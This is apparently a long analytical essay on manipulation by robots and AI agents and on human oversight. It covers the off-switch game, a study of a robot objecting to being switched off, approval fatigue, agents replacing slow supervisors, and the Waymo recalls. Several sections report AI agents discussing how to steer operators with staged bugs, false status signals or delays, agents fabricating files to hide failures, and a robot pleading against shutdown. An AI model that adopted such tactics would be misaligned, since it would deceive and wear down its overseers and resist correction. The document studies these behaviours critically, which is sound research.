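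| Stage of training | Answers expressing such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning which of two answers is better | 38.2% |
| 200 steps into reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| 800 steps into reinforcement learning | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

The low final figure is more reliable than the peak. With 76 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from 34% to 58% at the peak and from 5% to 20% at the end. A second judge agreed with the first on 88% of the final version's answers but on only 55% of answers near the peak, which is little better than chance. The score of a larger model in the same family also fell, from 35.5% after learning from examples to 22.4% at the end. The test measures what a model writes, so its scores don't show whether the model has a lasting goal or how it would behave with real control over a computer or a robot.

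In the training that produced the fall, the reward came from a program that checked answers to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding, so the model could not earn more by influencing anyone. Williams and colleagues' chatbot got its reward from its users, and it learned to influence them. The two studies used different models and tests, but together they suggest that the effect of reinforcement learning varies a great deal with whether the reward depends on people. The fall therefore does not show that reinforcement learning generally makes systems less inclined to influence people.

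Neither study involved a robot. A direct test would be to train two copies of the same delivery robot, one scored on measured delivery times and the other on predicted times, and count how often each blocks a door.

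## When influence is manipulation

A delivery robot that blocks a doorway until somebody lets it in is a nuisance, but few people would call it manipulative. The resident can see what it is doing and opens the door to get rid of it. A companion robot that looks sad whenever its owner reaches for the off switch seems more troubling, even though it takes up none of her space and only a few minutes of her time.

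Influence is manipulation when it is wrongful because of how it works or whom it serves, but philosophers disagree about which features make it wrongful. Few of them define manipulation as wrongful influence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026). Under that definition, people would have to decide that an act was wrong before they could call it manipulation, so calling it manipulation could never help explain *why* it was wrong. Philosophers who offer rival accounts look for another fact about the influence that explains why it is wrong.

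### Hidden, irrational or self-serving

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The companion robot's owner sees its sad face, but she doesn't know that the software picks that face because owners who see it tend to leave the robot on. Because she hasn't noticed this influence, she can neither resist it nor agree to it.

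Other philosophers define manipulation by how it relates to the person's reasoning. Very little would count as manipulation if the influence had to bypass reasoning altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. But a definition that covered every influence except rational argument would be too broad, since it would include dressing smartly for a job interview.

Robert Noggle's account falls between these extremes. On his view, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Massimo Renzo adds that manipulators exploit a person's reasoning for their own ends rather than disabling it. The companion robot's owner reasons sensibly from "it is upset" to "I should leave it on", but her starting belief is mistaken and came from the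 robot.

*A Scenario Analysis of Ethical Issues in Dark Patterns and Their Research* (2025) raises a difficulty for all such accounts. If most people decide by intuition and feeling anyway, interference with their rationality can hardly show which influences are unethical. This is a good objection to any account that expects people to reason without emotion. It is weaker against Noggle's, because feelings can also fit the facts, as fear does in a burning building, or fail to fit them, as pity does when someone feels it for a machine that has nothing to be sad about.

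Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, define manipulation as a robot exploiting how a user thinks or feels to steer her in ways that mainly serve the system or its designer, and not what she would want on reflection. They accept influence that serves the user's own goals, is transparent and leaves her free to refuse. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes a common worry of this kind, that robots will promote their makers' products, especially to children and older people who may not notice.

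But manipulation can benefit its target. Suppose a woman who has left an abusive partner is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into staying away. The friend may be right to do so, but it would have been better to find an honest way to help her. An account based only on interests cannot explain why honesty would have been better.

### Four properties and how to test for them

Carroll and colleagues (2023) discuss how researchers might measure incentive, intent, covertness and harm in an AI system. The companion robot example shows how each measurement would work and where it becomes difficult.

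Engineers can use a causal influence diagram to look for an incentive to influence the owner. They also need to examine the training data, because the robot may have learned its sad faces by imitation. An incentive alone does not prove manipulation, and it is not necessary either, because an untrained system with random settings could manipulate someone by chance.

A system has **intent**, in Carroll and colleagues' sense, if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Hal Ashton, one of the paper's authors, had earlier proposed four conditions. Applied to the companion robot, they require that:

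- it had an alternative, such as a neutral face
- it can detect the result, which is that the owner's hand moves away from the switch
- it foresees that the sad face will cause this result
- the result benefits it.

Foresight is the hardest to establish, because a trained policy may contain no explicit prediction for an engineer to inspect. Carroll and colleagues suggest checking instead whether the system adapts when its actions have different effects. An engineer could retrain the robot in homes where a timer switches it off whatever the owner does. If it stops looking sad in those homes but not in others, the display depends on its effect on the owner. Williams and colleagues' chatbot similarly encouraged harmful behaviour only in the few users who rewarded it for doing so.

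**Covertness** is how unaware a person is of the way the system is trying to change them. Researchers could ask owners, but owners may misunderstand the robot, and asking about a trick encourages them to say they noticed it. If 60% of owners say the robot used sad faces to stay on, and 45% say it dimmed its lights to stay on, which it never did, only the difference of 15 percentage points suggests that anyone noticed the real trick. A less direct measure is how well owners understand how the robot works, which researchers could test, for example, by checking how accurately owners predict what it will do.

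Researchers test for **harm** by comparing how the person fares with how she would have fared if the system had not acted. If the sad face keeps the owner up for an extra hour, she has lost an hour's sleep compared with owning a neutral-looking robot, but she may be less lonely and better off than if she owned no robot. Carroll and colleagues warn that the choice of comparison can hide a judgment about which changes in a person are good or bad.

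They do not combine the four properties into an agreed definition. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, use a definition that leaves out harm. It counts a system as manipulative if the system acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. If the definition left out covertness as well, it would cover far too much. It would include, for example, a tutoring program that chooses the order of maths exercises, because the program changes students' beliefs on purpose and must do so to be useful.

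### Guilt trips, nudges and machines without intentions

Guilt trips are a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. If the companion robot tells its owner how lonely it will be while she is out, she knows what it is trying to get her to do. Many people also call nagging manipulative, even though a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone makes no secret of the aim. This is a problem for the reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden.

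Noggle's account deals with guilt trips better, because the guilt is excessive and therefore a faulty emotion, even though the tactic is visible. But nagging and threats to sulk need not create a false belief or unsuitable feeling. They make it unpleasant to refuse, so some philosophers treat pressure short of coercion as another kind of manipulation. Defining manipulation as "trickery or pressure" fits more cases, but it doesn't explain what the two have in common. In 2025 Noggle proposed that both work by causing mistakes, since a person who gives in to pressure acts against her better judgment. Franklin and colleagues take a more practical view and treat covertness as a useful but sometimes misleading sign of manipulation.

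Well-meant nudges create the opposite problem, because they can be hidden without seeming wrong. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon says that 90% survive than if the surgeon says that 10% die. Defenders of nudging point out that the surgeon has to put it one way or the other, just as a robot arm has to hold out a cup at some angle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a passenger on a crowded train cannot avoid bumping into people, but this does not entitle him to shove a rival for a job out of the door.

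Alan Strudler's version of the hidden-influence account offers a better defence of harmless nudges. He describes manipulation as influence that succeeds only because the person doesn't know how it works. If the robot arm explained that it had turned the handle towards her to keep her from burning her fingers, she would still take the handle. If the companion robot explained why it looked sad, its owner might well switch it off. Researchers could test for this by explaining the influence to half the participants in an experiment and checking whether it still worked on them.

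It is also hard to say what a trained system intends, but manipulation may not require a conscious plan even in people. Marcia Baron argues that it is enough to aim to get one's way and be reckless about how. In Kate Manne's example, Joan sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. She manipulates them by making them feel guilty, even though she doesn't consciously mean to.

Michael Klenk's account of manipulation suits machines particularly well. He holds that manipulators are negligent because they disregard whether their method shows the other person any good reason to do what they want. Training a companion robot with a reward that depends only on how long it stays on fits this account, because giving the user a good reason to leave it on and faking a sob earn the same reward if they work equally well. Other philosophers apply "manipulation" in the full sense only to people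 and call what machines do "manipulation-like". A designer might also be at fault for taking too little care to prevent it, and Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for safety regardless of any conclusions about a system's intent.

### Six cases

The table applies the accounts to six kinds of influence. "Her" refers to the person influenced.

| Case | Is it hidden from her? | Does it worsen her reasoning? | Does it serve others against her interests? | Does it press her? |
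|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car edges into a lane so that a driver brakes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A car keeps drivers unsure whether it will avoid a crash | Its objective is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robot arm hands over a cup so that she takes the handle | Often | No | No | No |
| A social robot feigns sadness so that she leaves it on | The pretence is | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| A client hires a courier without telling her the purpose | The purpose is | Only if the purpose would matter to her | Depends on the purpose | Only if she badly needs the money |
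| A robot gradually changes what its user likes | Usually | Depends on how | Depends on whether her old or new preferences count | Rarely |

The car that hides whether it will stop is manipulative on all the accounts, and the feigned sadness is on nearly all of them. The accounts differ most clearly on the car that edges into a lane. It benefits at the other driver's expense, but she understands what is happening and reasons correctly about it. If benefiting at her expense were enough to make this manipulation, taking the last loaf of bread in a shop would be manipulation too. The better objection is that the car pressures her into letting it in.

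In the cup example, whether the arm manipulates the user depends on whose interests the movement serves. Suppose the arm instead turns the handle to whatever angle saves it half a second, and the user has to twist her wrist. She is no more likely to notice than before, but the movement now inconveniences her so that the robot can work faster.

Under Strudler's condition, a client need not tell the courier that a package is a birthday present, because she would deliver it just as willingly if she knew, whereas a client who sends stolen goods relies on her ignorance. If the client is an AI agent that has no idea whether she would object, Klenk's charge of negligence fits better than a charge of deceit.

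Shlomo Cohen (2025) argues that manipulation has no strict definition, and that cases resemble the clearest examples to varying degrees. Relevant features include exploitation of a psychological weakness, lack of transparency and unwanted effects on the person. On this view, it is a mistake to look for the exact point at which a robot's helpful suggestions become manipulative.

### Can motion alone manipulate?

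Some philosophers hold that manipulation must work on a person's mind, whereas a moving robot mainly changes the person's situation. In an example from Joel Rudinow, a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to be suicidal in front of a police officer, who takes him to hospital. The psychiatrist there isn't fooled, but hospital rules require her to admit him at the officer's request. The man has changed what the officer believes, but he has changed only the options open to the psychiatrist. Claudia Mills would reserve the word "manipulation" for morally troubling influence of the kind he uses on the officer.

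By that standard, a merging car treats the driver as the man treats the psychiatrist. The driver knows what is happening and has only one sensible option left. Carroll and colleagues call it coercion when someone is left with only one acceptable choice, and they class influence as coercive if the person is aware of it but doesn't assent.

"Coercion" sounds too strong for an ordinary merge, though. Patricia Greenspan suggests that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of the relationship between the people involved, and that idea is useful here. Drivers generally accept a car joining their lane if it signals and leaves a reasonable gap. A car that makes another driver brake hard violates those terms. The delivery robot in the doorway usually leaves the resident acceptable options, such as waiting or using another door, so it inconveniences her without coercing her.

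Movement can also deceive. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago deceives Othello mostly by what he says, but he also plants a handkerchief where it will feed Othello's suspicion. A robot car could drift towards a lane that it has no plan to enter, so that the driver there hangs back. A delivery robot could pretend to struggle at a kerb that it can climb, so that a passer-by lifts it. These movements work by giving people false beliefs, so motion alone can manipulate. (A robot footballer that feints also deceives, but its opponents have agreed to a game in which feints are allowed.)

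With the payoffs used earlier for the merge, a driver can lose the same amount whether or not the other car deceives her. Suppose one car never pulls back once it has begun to merge. The driver brakes and gets −1 instead of the 2 she would have had if the car had waited. Another car always pulls back if she holds her speed, but behaves so erratically that she can't tell it would. She brakes for this car too, and again gets −1 when she could have had 2.

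She loses three points either way, so an account based only on interests treats the two cars alike. But if she knew everything about the cars, she would still brake for the one that never pulls back, but not for the erratic one, so only the erratic car relies on her ignorance. The car that never pulls back doesn't manipulate her, but it is far more dangerous, which is a reason not to treat manipulation as the only way a robot's influence can be wrong.

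### Robots that change what people like

Companion robots that learn their owners' tastes and adapt to them may also change those tastes. Adapting to an owner changes what she does, and Franklin and Ashton (2022) point out in *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics* that what people do can create new preferences as well as express old ones.

Suppose a robot's owner has no preference between watching television and reading. On 80% of evenings she does whatever the robot suggests, and on the rest she does the other thing. The robot happens to suggest television first, and she accepts, so it keeps suggesting television. After 100 evenings, it has recorded about 80 evenings of television and 20 of reading, which looks like a strong preference although she started with none. If it had suggested reading first, the numbers would be reversed. After months of television she may come to prefer it,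 and the robot's estimate will then be correct because its suggestions changed her preference.

Franklin and Ashton wrote a short position paper and ran no experiment. Their conclusion that any change in behaviour caused by a robot produces new preferences is too strong, since a driver who brakes for a merging car doesn't come to prefer braking. The argument is more persuasive for behaviour that a robot encourages every day. They also warn that a robot could serve its own objective by making people's wishes easier to predict.

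Andriella and colleagues distinguish manipulation that designers build in, for example by rewarding engagement, from manipulation that emerges as a robot learns from behaviour it has already influenced. They describe therapy robots that avoid challenging but necessary exercises because patients prefer comfortable ones. The patient enjoys her sessions more but may recover more slowly. Because the robot's engagement score goes up, evaluators cannot detect the problem from the score alone and have to check the robot's influence against the patient's own goals.

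A physical body may strengthen these effects, but the evidence is mixed. Andriella and colleagues cite a review of 65 studies which found that people generally view a physical robot more favourably than a virtual one. They also cite evidence that patients follow health instructions from a robot more than from a tablet. But other experiments found no difference in trust between a robot and its on-screen version, or between a robot and a smart speaker. Trust and obedience also differ from a lasting change in preferences.

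People can become deeply attached to robots. Andriella and colleagues mention a care-home resident who refused to sleep without Paro, a robotic seal. This may be harmful dependence, or the resident may have found something comforting. Most people form new attachments throughout their lives, so a change in preferences is not by itself evidence of manipulation. It matters how the robot caused the change, and whether the person would endorse it if they understood how it happened.

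### The European Union's ban

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans some manipulative systems outright. Franklin and colleagues analyse the version that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, and the final ban has largely the same structure. It applies only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
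2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability.

The words "aim or effect" mean that nobody has to intend the distortion, but "purposefully" seems to require intent. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 reduce this tension by recognizing that a system may learn manipulative techniques its provider never intended. They also leave lawful persuasion outside the ban.

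The harm threshold excludes many cases that philosophers would call manipulation. A companion robot that feigned sadness once to keep its user up an hour late would not break the law, because an hour of lost sleep is not significant harm. A year of such evenings might count, since the Act covers harms that build up over time. Still, *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) doubts that the Act will prevent the harm that chatbots can do through long series of seemingly insignificant conversations. The paper also argues that telling users they are dealing with an AI system doesn't stop them from becoming attached to it, and cites evidence that such labels can deepen their trust.

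Franklin and colleagues wanted the law to cover preferences as well as behaviour, because a system that changes what someone likes now could lead her to do something harmful much later. The final text still refers only to behaviour. A robot that slowly changed its owner's tastes would therefore fall under the ban only after the change had distorted a decision and made significant harm likely.

The wording doesn't limit "techniques" to speech or images, so a robot's movement could qualify. An ordinary merge would not, even if it ended in a crash, because the other driver can see what the car is doing and can still make an informed decision. A car that bluffs about whether it will stop comes much closer, because it deceives her into braking when she otherwise wouldn't. If she loses only a few seconds, the harm is too small, but if sudden braking is likely to cause a collision, the case could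 meet all four conditions.

Another obstacle is that, under Article 2 of the Act as passed in 2024, the ban on manipulation is not among the few provisions that apply to high-risk AI systems in road vehicles, which have their own approval rules. On a literal reading, the ban could apply to a delivery robot that faked a breakdown in the middle of a road, but not to a robot car that bluffed at a junction, although the car could do far more damage.

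## When the person influenced is the supervisor

A construction robot needs the site supervisor's approval before it drills through a wall. She can let it go ahead, tell it to drill elsewhere or switch it off. If the robot earns reward for each finished hole, its reward depends on her decision, much as a merging car's reward depends on the driver in the next lane. The robot therefore has an incentive to influence her.

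Influence over a supervisor can do more damage than influence over a driver. A supervisor provides oversight, meaning she can see what a system is doing and correct or stop it. Anything that makes her quicker to approve a bad hole may also make her slower to notice the robot's other faults, including its influence on other people. If the manufacturer trains the next version of the robot on her approvals, the damage spreads to other sites.

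### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when a robot has a reason to let a person switch it off. Earlier researchers could at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

In the game, the robot moves first. It can act at once without consulting the human, announce its plan and wait for her decision, or switch itself off. The action is worth $U$ to her, and only she knows $U$. The robot's goal is to make her as well off as possible.

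Suppose there is a 60% chance that the wall is clear, in which case the hole is worth 10 to the supervisor, and a 40% chance that it hides a water pipe, in which case the hole is worth −10 to her. She knows where the pipes are.

| What the robot does | Clear wall (60%) | Hidden pipe (40%) | Average value to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drills at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
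| Waits for her decision | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because she stops only the harmful holes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measure the robot's incentive to wait as

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she lets the robot act. Here $\Delta$ is $6-2=4$. They prove that $\Delta$ is never negative if she always decides correctly, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her.

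The robot defers to its supervisor because her decision contains information, not because it has a rule to obey her. If she approved holes at random with probability $p$, waiting would be worth $2p$, which is never more than the 2 it gets by drilling at once. The robot would therefore have no reason to protect a switch that worked at random.

### How reliable the supervisor has to be

Now suppose the supervisor makes the right decision with probability $r$, whichever kind of wall it is. Waiting is then worth

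$$0.6 \times 10r - 0.4 \times 10(1-r) = 10r - 4$$

This exceeds 2 only if $r$ is above 0.6. If the robot were instead 95% sure the wall was clear, drilling at once would be worth 9, and waiting would be better only if she was right more than 95% of the time. With these payoffs, the robot should defer only to someone more reliable than its own best guess.

It is sometimes sensible for a robot to override its supervisor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. But the same reasoning would lead a robot that is 95% sure and wrong to override a competent supervisor.

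People also tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this with the formula

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a more erratic person. With $\beta$ at 5, she makes the wrong decision 12% of the time when the action is worth 10 or −10, and 45% of the time when it is worth 1 or −1. If the robot's estimate of $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, its incentive to wait is

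$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi'$ is how quickly her chance of approving rises with the action's value, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow the real value. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it just as often but at random.

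Suppose the supervisor never makes a mistake and the robot expects the hole to be worth 2. If the standard deviation of the robot's estimate is 10, waiting is worth about 3.1 more than drilling. If the standard deviation is 1, the advantage falls below 0.01, so even a tiny loss from the delay would make the robot drill at once.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance, because a robot that is too uncertain keeps asking and becomes too inefficient to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of efficiency is larger when the robot has more actions to choose from.

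### A robot paid for finished work

In the game, the robot's goal is to advance the supervisor's own interests. Suppose instead that it earns 10 for any completed hole, and a lock keeps the drill from starting without her approval. If she decides freely, she approves 60% of holes, and the robot earns 6 on average. If it can get her to approve every time, it earns 10, and her average falls from 6 to 2.

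Partial success has the same effect on a smaller scale. If the robot persuades her to approve a fraction $m$ of the holes she should refuse, it earns $6+4m$ and she gets $6-4m$, so she loses as much as it gains.

A robot that really maximised her interests would have the opposite incentive, because it would benefit from her being well informed. If she decided correctly only 80% of the time, waiting would be worth 4, and showing her a better scan could raise that to 6.

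The most serious objection to the off-switch game is that it assumes the robot is trying to serve its supervisor. Engineers can count the holes a robot finishes, but they cannot write down everything its supervisor cares about. The game shows that uncertainty about her interests can support oversight once a robot has the right aim, but not how to build a robot with that aim.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another limit of their model, which is that the robot learns about the human's wishes only from what she does with the switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. A drilling robot with its own pipe detector would have such a source.

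The game also consists of a single decision, in which waiting has no downside and the robot cannot change the human's judgment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues intend it as a simple stand-in for situations that may include communication, deception and coercion. But a supervisor who approves hundreds of actions a month can be persuaded or worn down, and then the robot learns less from her approval about what is good for her.

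### A robot that objected to being switched off

People sometimes give in when a robot objects to being switched off. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, had 85 people interact with a small humanoid robot and then let them choose whether to switch it off. The robot behaved socially with some participants and more like a machine with others. About half of each group then heard it object and ask to stay on.

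Of the 43 people who heard the objection, 13 (30%) left the robot on. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 45%. People hesitated longest when the robot that objected had behaved like a machine. The researchers had not expected this, and suggested that an emotional plea clashed with the impression people had already formed.

If a plea worked 30% of the time when the site supervisor would otherwise have refused a hole, her average would fall from 6 to 4.8 and the robot's would rise from 6 to 7.2. The experiment can't support the 30% figure for a building site, because leaving a small robot switched on in a laboratory harms nobody. Someone who knew the drill was about to hit a pipe would have a much better reason to ignore the plea. The researchers also scripted the objection, so the experiment is evidence about how people respond, not about whether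 a robot would learn to object.

### Supervisors who stop looking

Oversight can weaken even when a system doesn't plead with its supervisor. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising wears down the abilities it requires. They write mainly about software agents, which repeatedly ask their users for permission to continue. Users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Even experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

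The problem is older than AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues connect it to the "irony of automation", which Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared when something unusual happens and they have to take over.

In the building-site example, the supervisor's inattention lowers her average and raises the robot's. Suppose she examines a fraction $a$ of the robot's requests properly and approves the rest unread. Her average is $2+4a$, and a robot paid for finished holes earns $10-4a$. If she examines a quarter of the requests, she gets 3 and the robot gets 9. The robot gains just as it would from persuading her, although it has told her nothing false.

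Asking for approval more often doesn't necessarily help. If a supervisor can examine only 20 requests a day and a drilling robot sends her 200, she will approve 180 of them unread. For those 180 holes, she is no better off than if the robot had drilled without asking, but the site's records will show that a person approved every one.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that training can make this worse. Suppose a tired supervisor approves 90% of plans that come with a short, confident summary, but only 70% of plans whose summary lists what could go wrong. A developer who treats approvals as a sign of success will train the system to write confident summaries, which makes careful review harder and produces more quick approvals. Even if nobody intends it, the system can then exploit the person giving the ratings, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot could exploit its simulated users.

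A system might also learn which failures its supervisor is unlikely to check. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid their failures at a task, for instance by fabricating files.

Their position paper reports no new experiment, and much of its evidence comes from chatbots, coding tools and users' own reports. They respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine, they point out, returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they unfold. This is a good reason to expect supervision to be harder, but it doesn't show that people cannot learn to do it.

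A supervisor may object less often because the system has improved or because she is paying less attention. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors to tell the difference. If her refusals fall from 10% to 2% of requests but she still catches 45 of 50 planted errors, the system is probably making fewer mistakes. If she catches only 20, she is probably paying less attention.

### Machines that stop waiting

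A slow supervisor may also lose her role because the machine starts relying on another agent instead. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) examines this using Promise Theory, which Burgess developed for systems whose parts cannot fully control one another. In this theory, each agent can make promises only about its own behaviour, and every other agent judges for itself whether to rely on those promises.

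A machine waiting for a human's approval may treat her failure to reply in time as a broken promise, classify her as untrustworthy, and turn to something else for the next step. Burgess argues that without strict constraints, machines gain nothing from dealing with slow humans if a "good enough" substitute is available. One such substitute is a stored record of past behaviour.

This could happen even to a robot that cares only about the supervisor's interests. Say she is right 95% of the time, so her decision is worth 5.5 by the earlier formula, but the delay in consulting her reduces that by 2, to 3.5. A program trained on her past decisions is right 80% of the time and answers immediately, which is worth 4, so the robot consults the program instead.

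The calculation leaves out some of her value. She may know things the program has no data on, such as that a plumber moved a pipe this morning, and each time the robot skips her, the program loses a chance to learn from her. She may also be slow *because* the case is difficult. A robot that stops waiting for her after 30 seconds would then replace her most often in the cases where it and the program are least reliable.

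Burgess's argument is theoretical, and he presents no data on how often machines do this. He also treats the human as one supplier among several, whereas a supervisor has the right to make the machine wait. He suggests that people may need to limit how fast artificial systems act.

### What agents write about their operators

Some AI agents have publicly posted descriptions of human oversight as an obstacle. *How Agents Represent Humans* (Xu, Wu and Chang, 2026) studied Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in an archive of about 1.1 million posts and as many comments. A language model classified 5,248 statements as judging humans' morality, friendliness, competence or autonomy. About 53% of these were negative judgments of competence, often claiming that people are slow or fail to notice things.

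Xu and colleagues also searched for posts expressing hostility to humans and found a small set that went beyond ordinary complaints. Some discussed how to steer a human operator with staged bugs, false status signals, delayed responses or emotional mirroring. Others described human supervision as so unreliable that agents should build systems to bypass it.

A construction robot could use the same tactics. It might report a fault that didn't exist so that the supervisor would approve a quicker method, or delay a request until the end of her shift. But a post about a tactic is not evidence that an agent has used it, because the agent may be following a persona its owner chose or imitating stories about rebellious machines.

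The posts also don't show how common such ideas are. Xu and colleagues looked for hostile posts and did not estimate what share of all posts were hostile. They found some sign that hostile language spreads. Of 36 posts that used dehumanising labels such as "meatbags" and received comments, 11 had comments that used the same kind of label. The sample is very small, and the commenters may already have used similar language before reading the posts.

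### The Waymo car at a police traffic break

Oversight also fails when a machine doesn't respond to a legitimate instruction, even if the person giving it is alert and nobody has influenced her. On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco to clear debris. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across the lanes so that nobody can pass.

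A driverless Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol officers who were running a traffic break. According to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*, several officers blocked it with their vehicles, and it then stayed behind with the other traffic. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a passenger's video in which the car edges towards an opening and hesitates before a patrol car swerves into the gap.

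The car's movements don't show why it tried to pass. Its software may not have recognised the patrol cars' weaving as an instruction, or it may have recognised the instruction and given something else priority. Waymo had reported both kinds of fault at construction zones in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which states that its cars might enter closed zones at speed because they failed to recognise the zones or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. That filing predates the traffic break and does not explain the car's behaviour during it.

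It is also unclear why the car stopped. Any car that avoids collisions will stop when a patrol car fills the gap ahead, whether or not its software can recognize a police officer. The officers influenced the car as a merging robot car influences a human driver, by moving into the space ahead. The officers' own swerving was only a side effect of the car's attempt to pass, since it did not help the car make progress.

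Five days later, on 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The traffic break was a secondary reason for the decision. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. Three had done so on 5 November. Waymo said that these encounters caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

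Waymo's earlier attempt at correction had not been enough. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo stopped freeway service in May after similar incidents, recalled its cars in June and returned to freeways in July. The June recall covered 3,871 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the DMV noted that the November incidents came after corrective action and said that the ban would last until Waymo demonstrated an effective remedy.

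Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One covered closed freeway lanes, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that the company was still working on the remedy. The other covered intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. This second recall followed a different event from the traffic break, and Waymo had finished installing the update for it on 6 November, the day of the incident on Interstate 280.

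AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the crash that led to the recall over manual traffic control. On 8 May, a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car rolled forward and hit another vehicle. In the off-switch game, a robot switched off by the human stays off, but on a road, an instruction to stop still applies after the officer disappears from view, so the software has to remember it and recognise when somebody has cancelled it.

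California already had rules for reaching a driverless car through its operator, which the DMV announced in April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, companies must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, and officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. But a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 900 metres in 30 seconds and 3.6 kilometres in two minutes. Officers already weaving across a freeway need the car to respond to them directly, but a car that obeyed anyone who waved at it would be easy for strangers to stop.

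## Ways to limit influence

Designers have to choose which influence to allow, rather than ban all of it. A robot car forbidden to change anyone's behaviour could not merge into a full lane. Holding back could also break the rule, because, as Sagheb and colleagues point out, people may start to drive aggressively around a car that always yields. They argue that robots often need to influence people to work smoothly with them, but that this influence will harm people if nobody regulates it.

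### Charging the robot for what it costs others

A designer can subtract from the robot's reward any loss its action causes someone else. In the earlier merging example with payoffs, the car gains 5 points by merging instead of waiting, and the driver loses 3. If the car loses $w$ points for each point she loses, its net gain from merging is $5-3w$, so it merges only if $w$ is below about 1.67. It still merges if it gives her losses the same weight as its own gains ($w=1$), but waits if it gives them double weight ($w=2$).

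*Courteous Autonomous Cars* measures the driver's loss against a baseline, which is how well she could have done in some other situation. Written in terms of reward, the car maximises

$$R_R - w\,\max\{0,\ B - R_H\}$$

where $R_R$ is the car's own reward, $R_H$ is the driver's and $B$ is the baseline. The car loses points if she ends up below the baseline, but gains none for lifting her above it, because people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. Subtracting from a baseline also keeps the car from paying for troubles it didn't cause, such as a traffic jam that would have delayed her anyway.

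The car's choice can depend on the baseline. Suppose the car can also drop back to leave the driver extra room, which lowers its own payoff by 1 point and raises hers from 2 to 3. With these payoffs, the paper's three baselines lead to three different policies.

| Baseline | Her payoff in it | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| The car is not on the road | 2 | Merges if $w$ is below 1.67, otherwise waits |
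| The car does all it can to help her | 3 | Merges if $w$ is below 1.5, otherwise drops back |
| The car carries on as before, having already started to move over | −1 | Merges whatever the weight |

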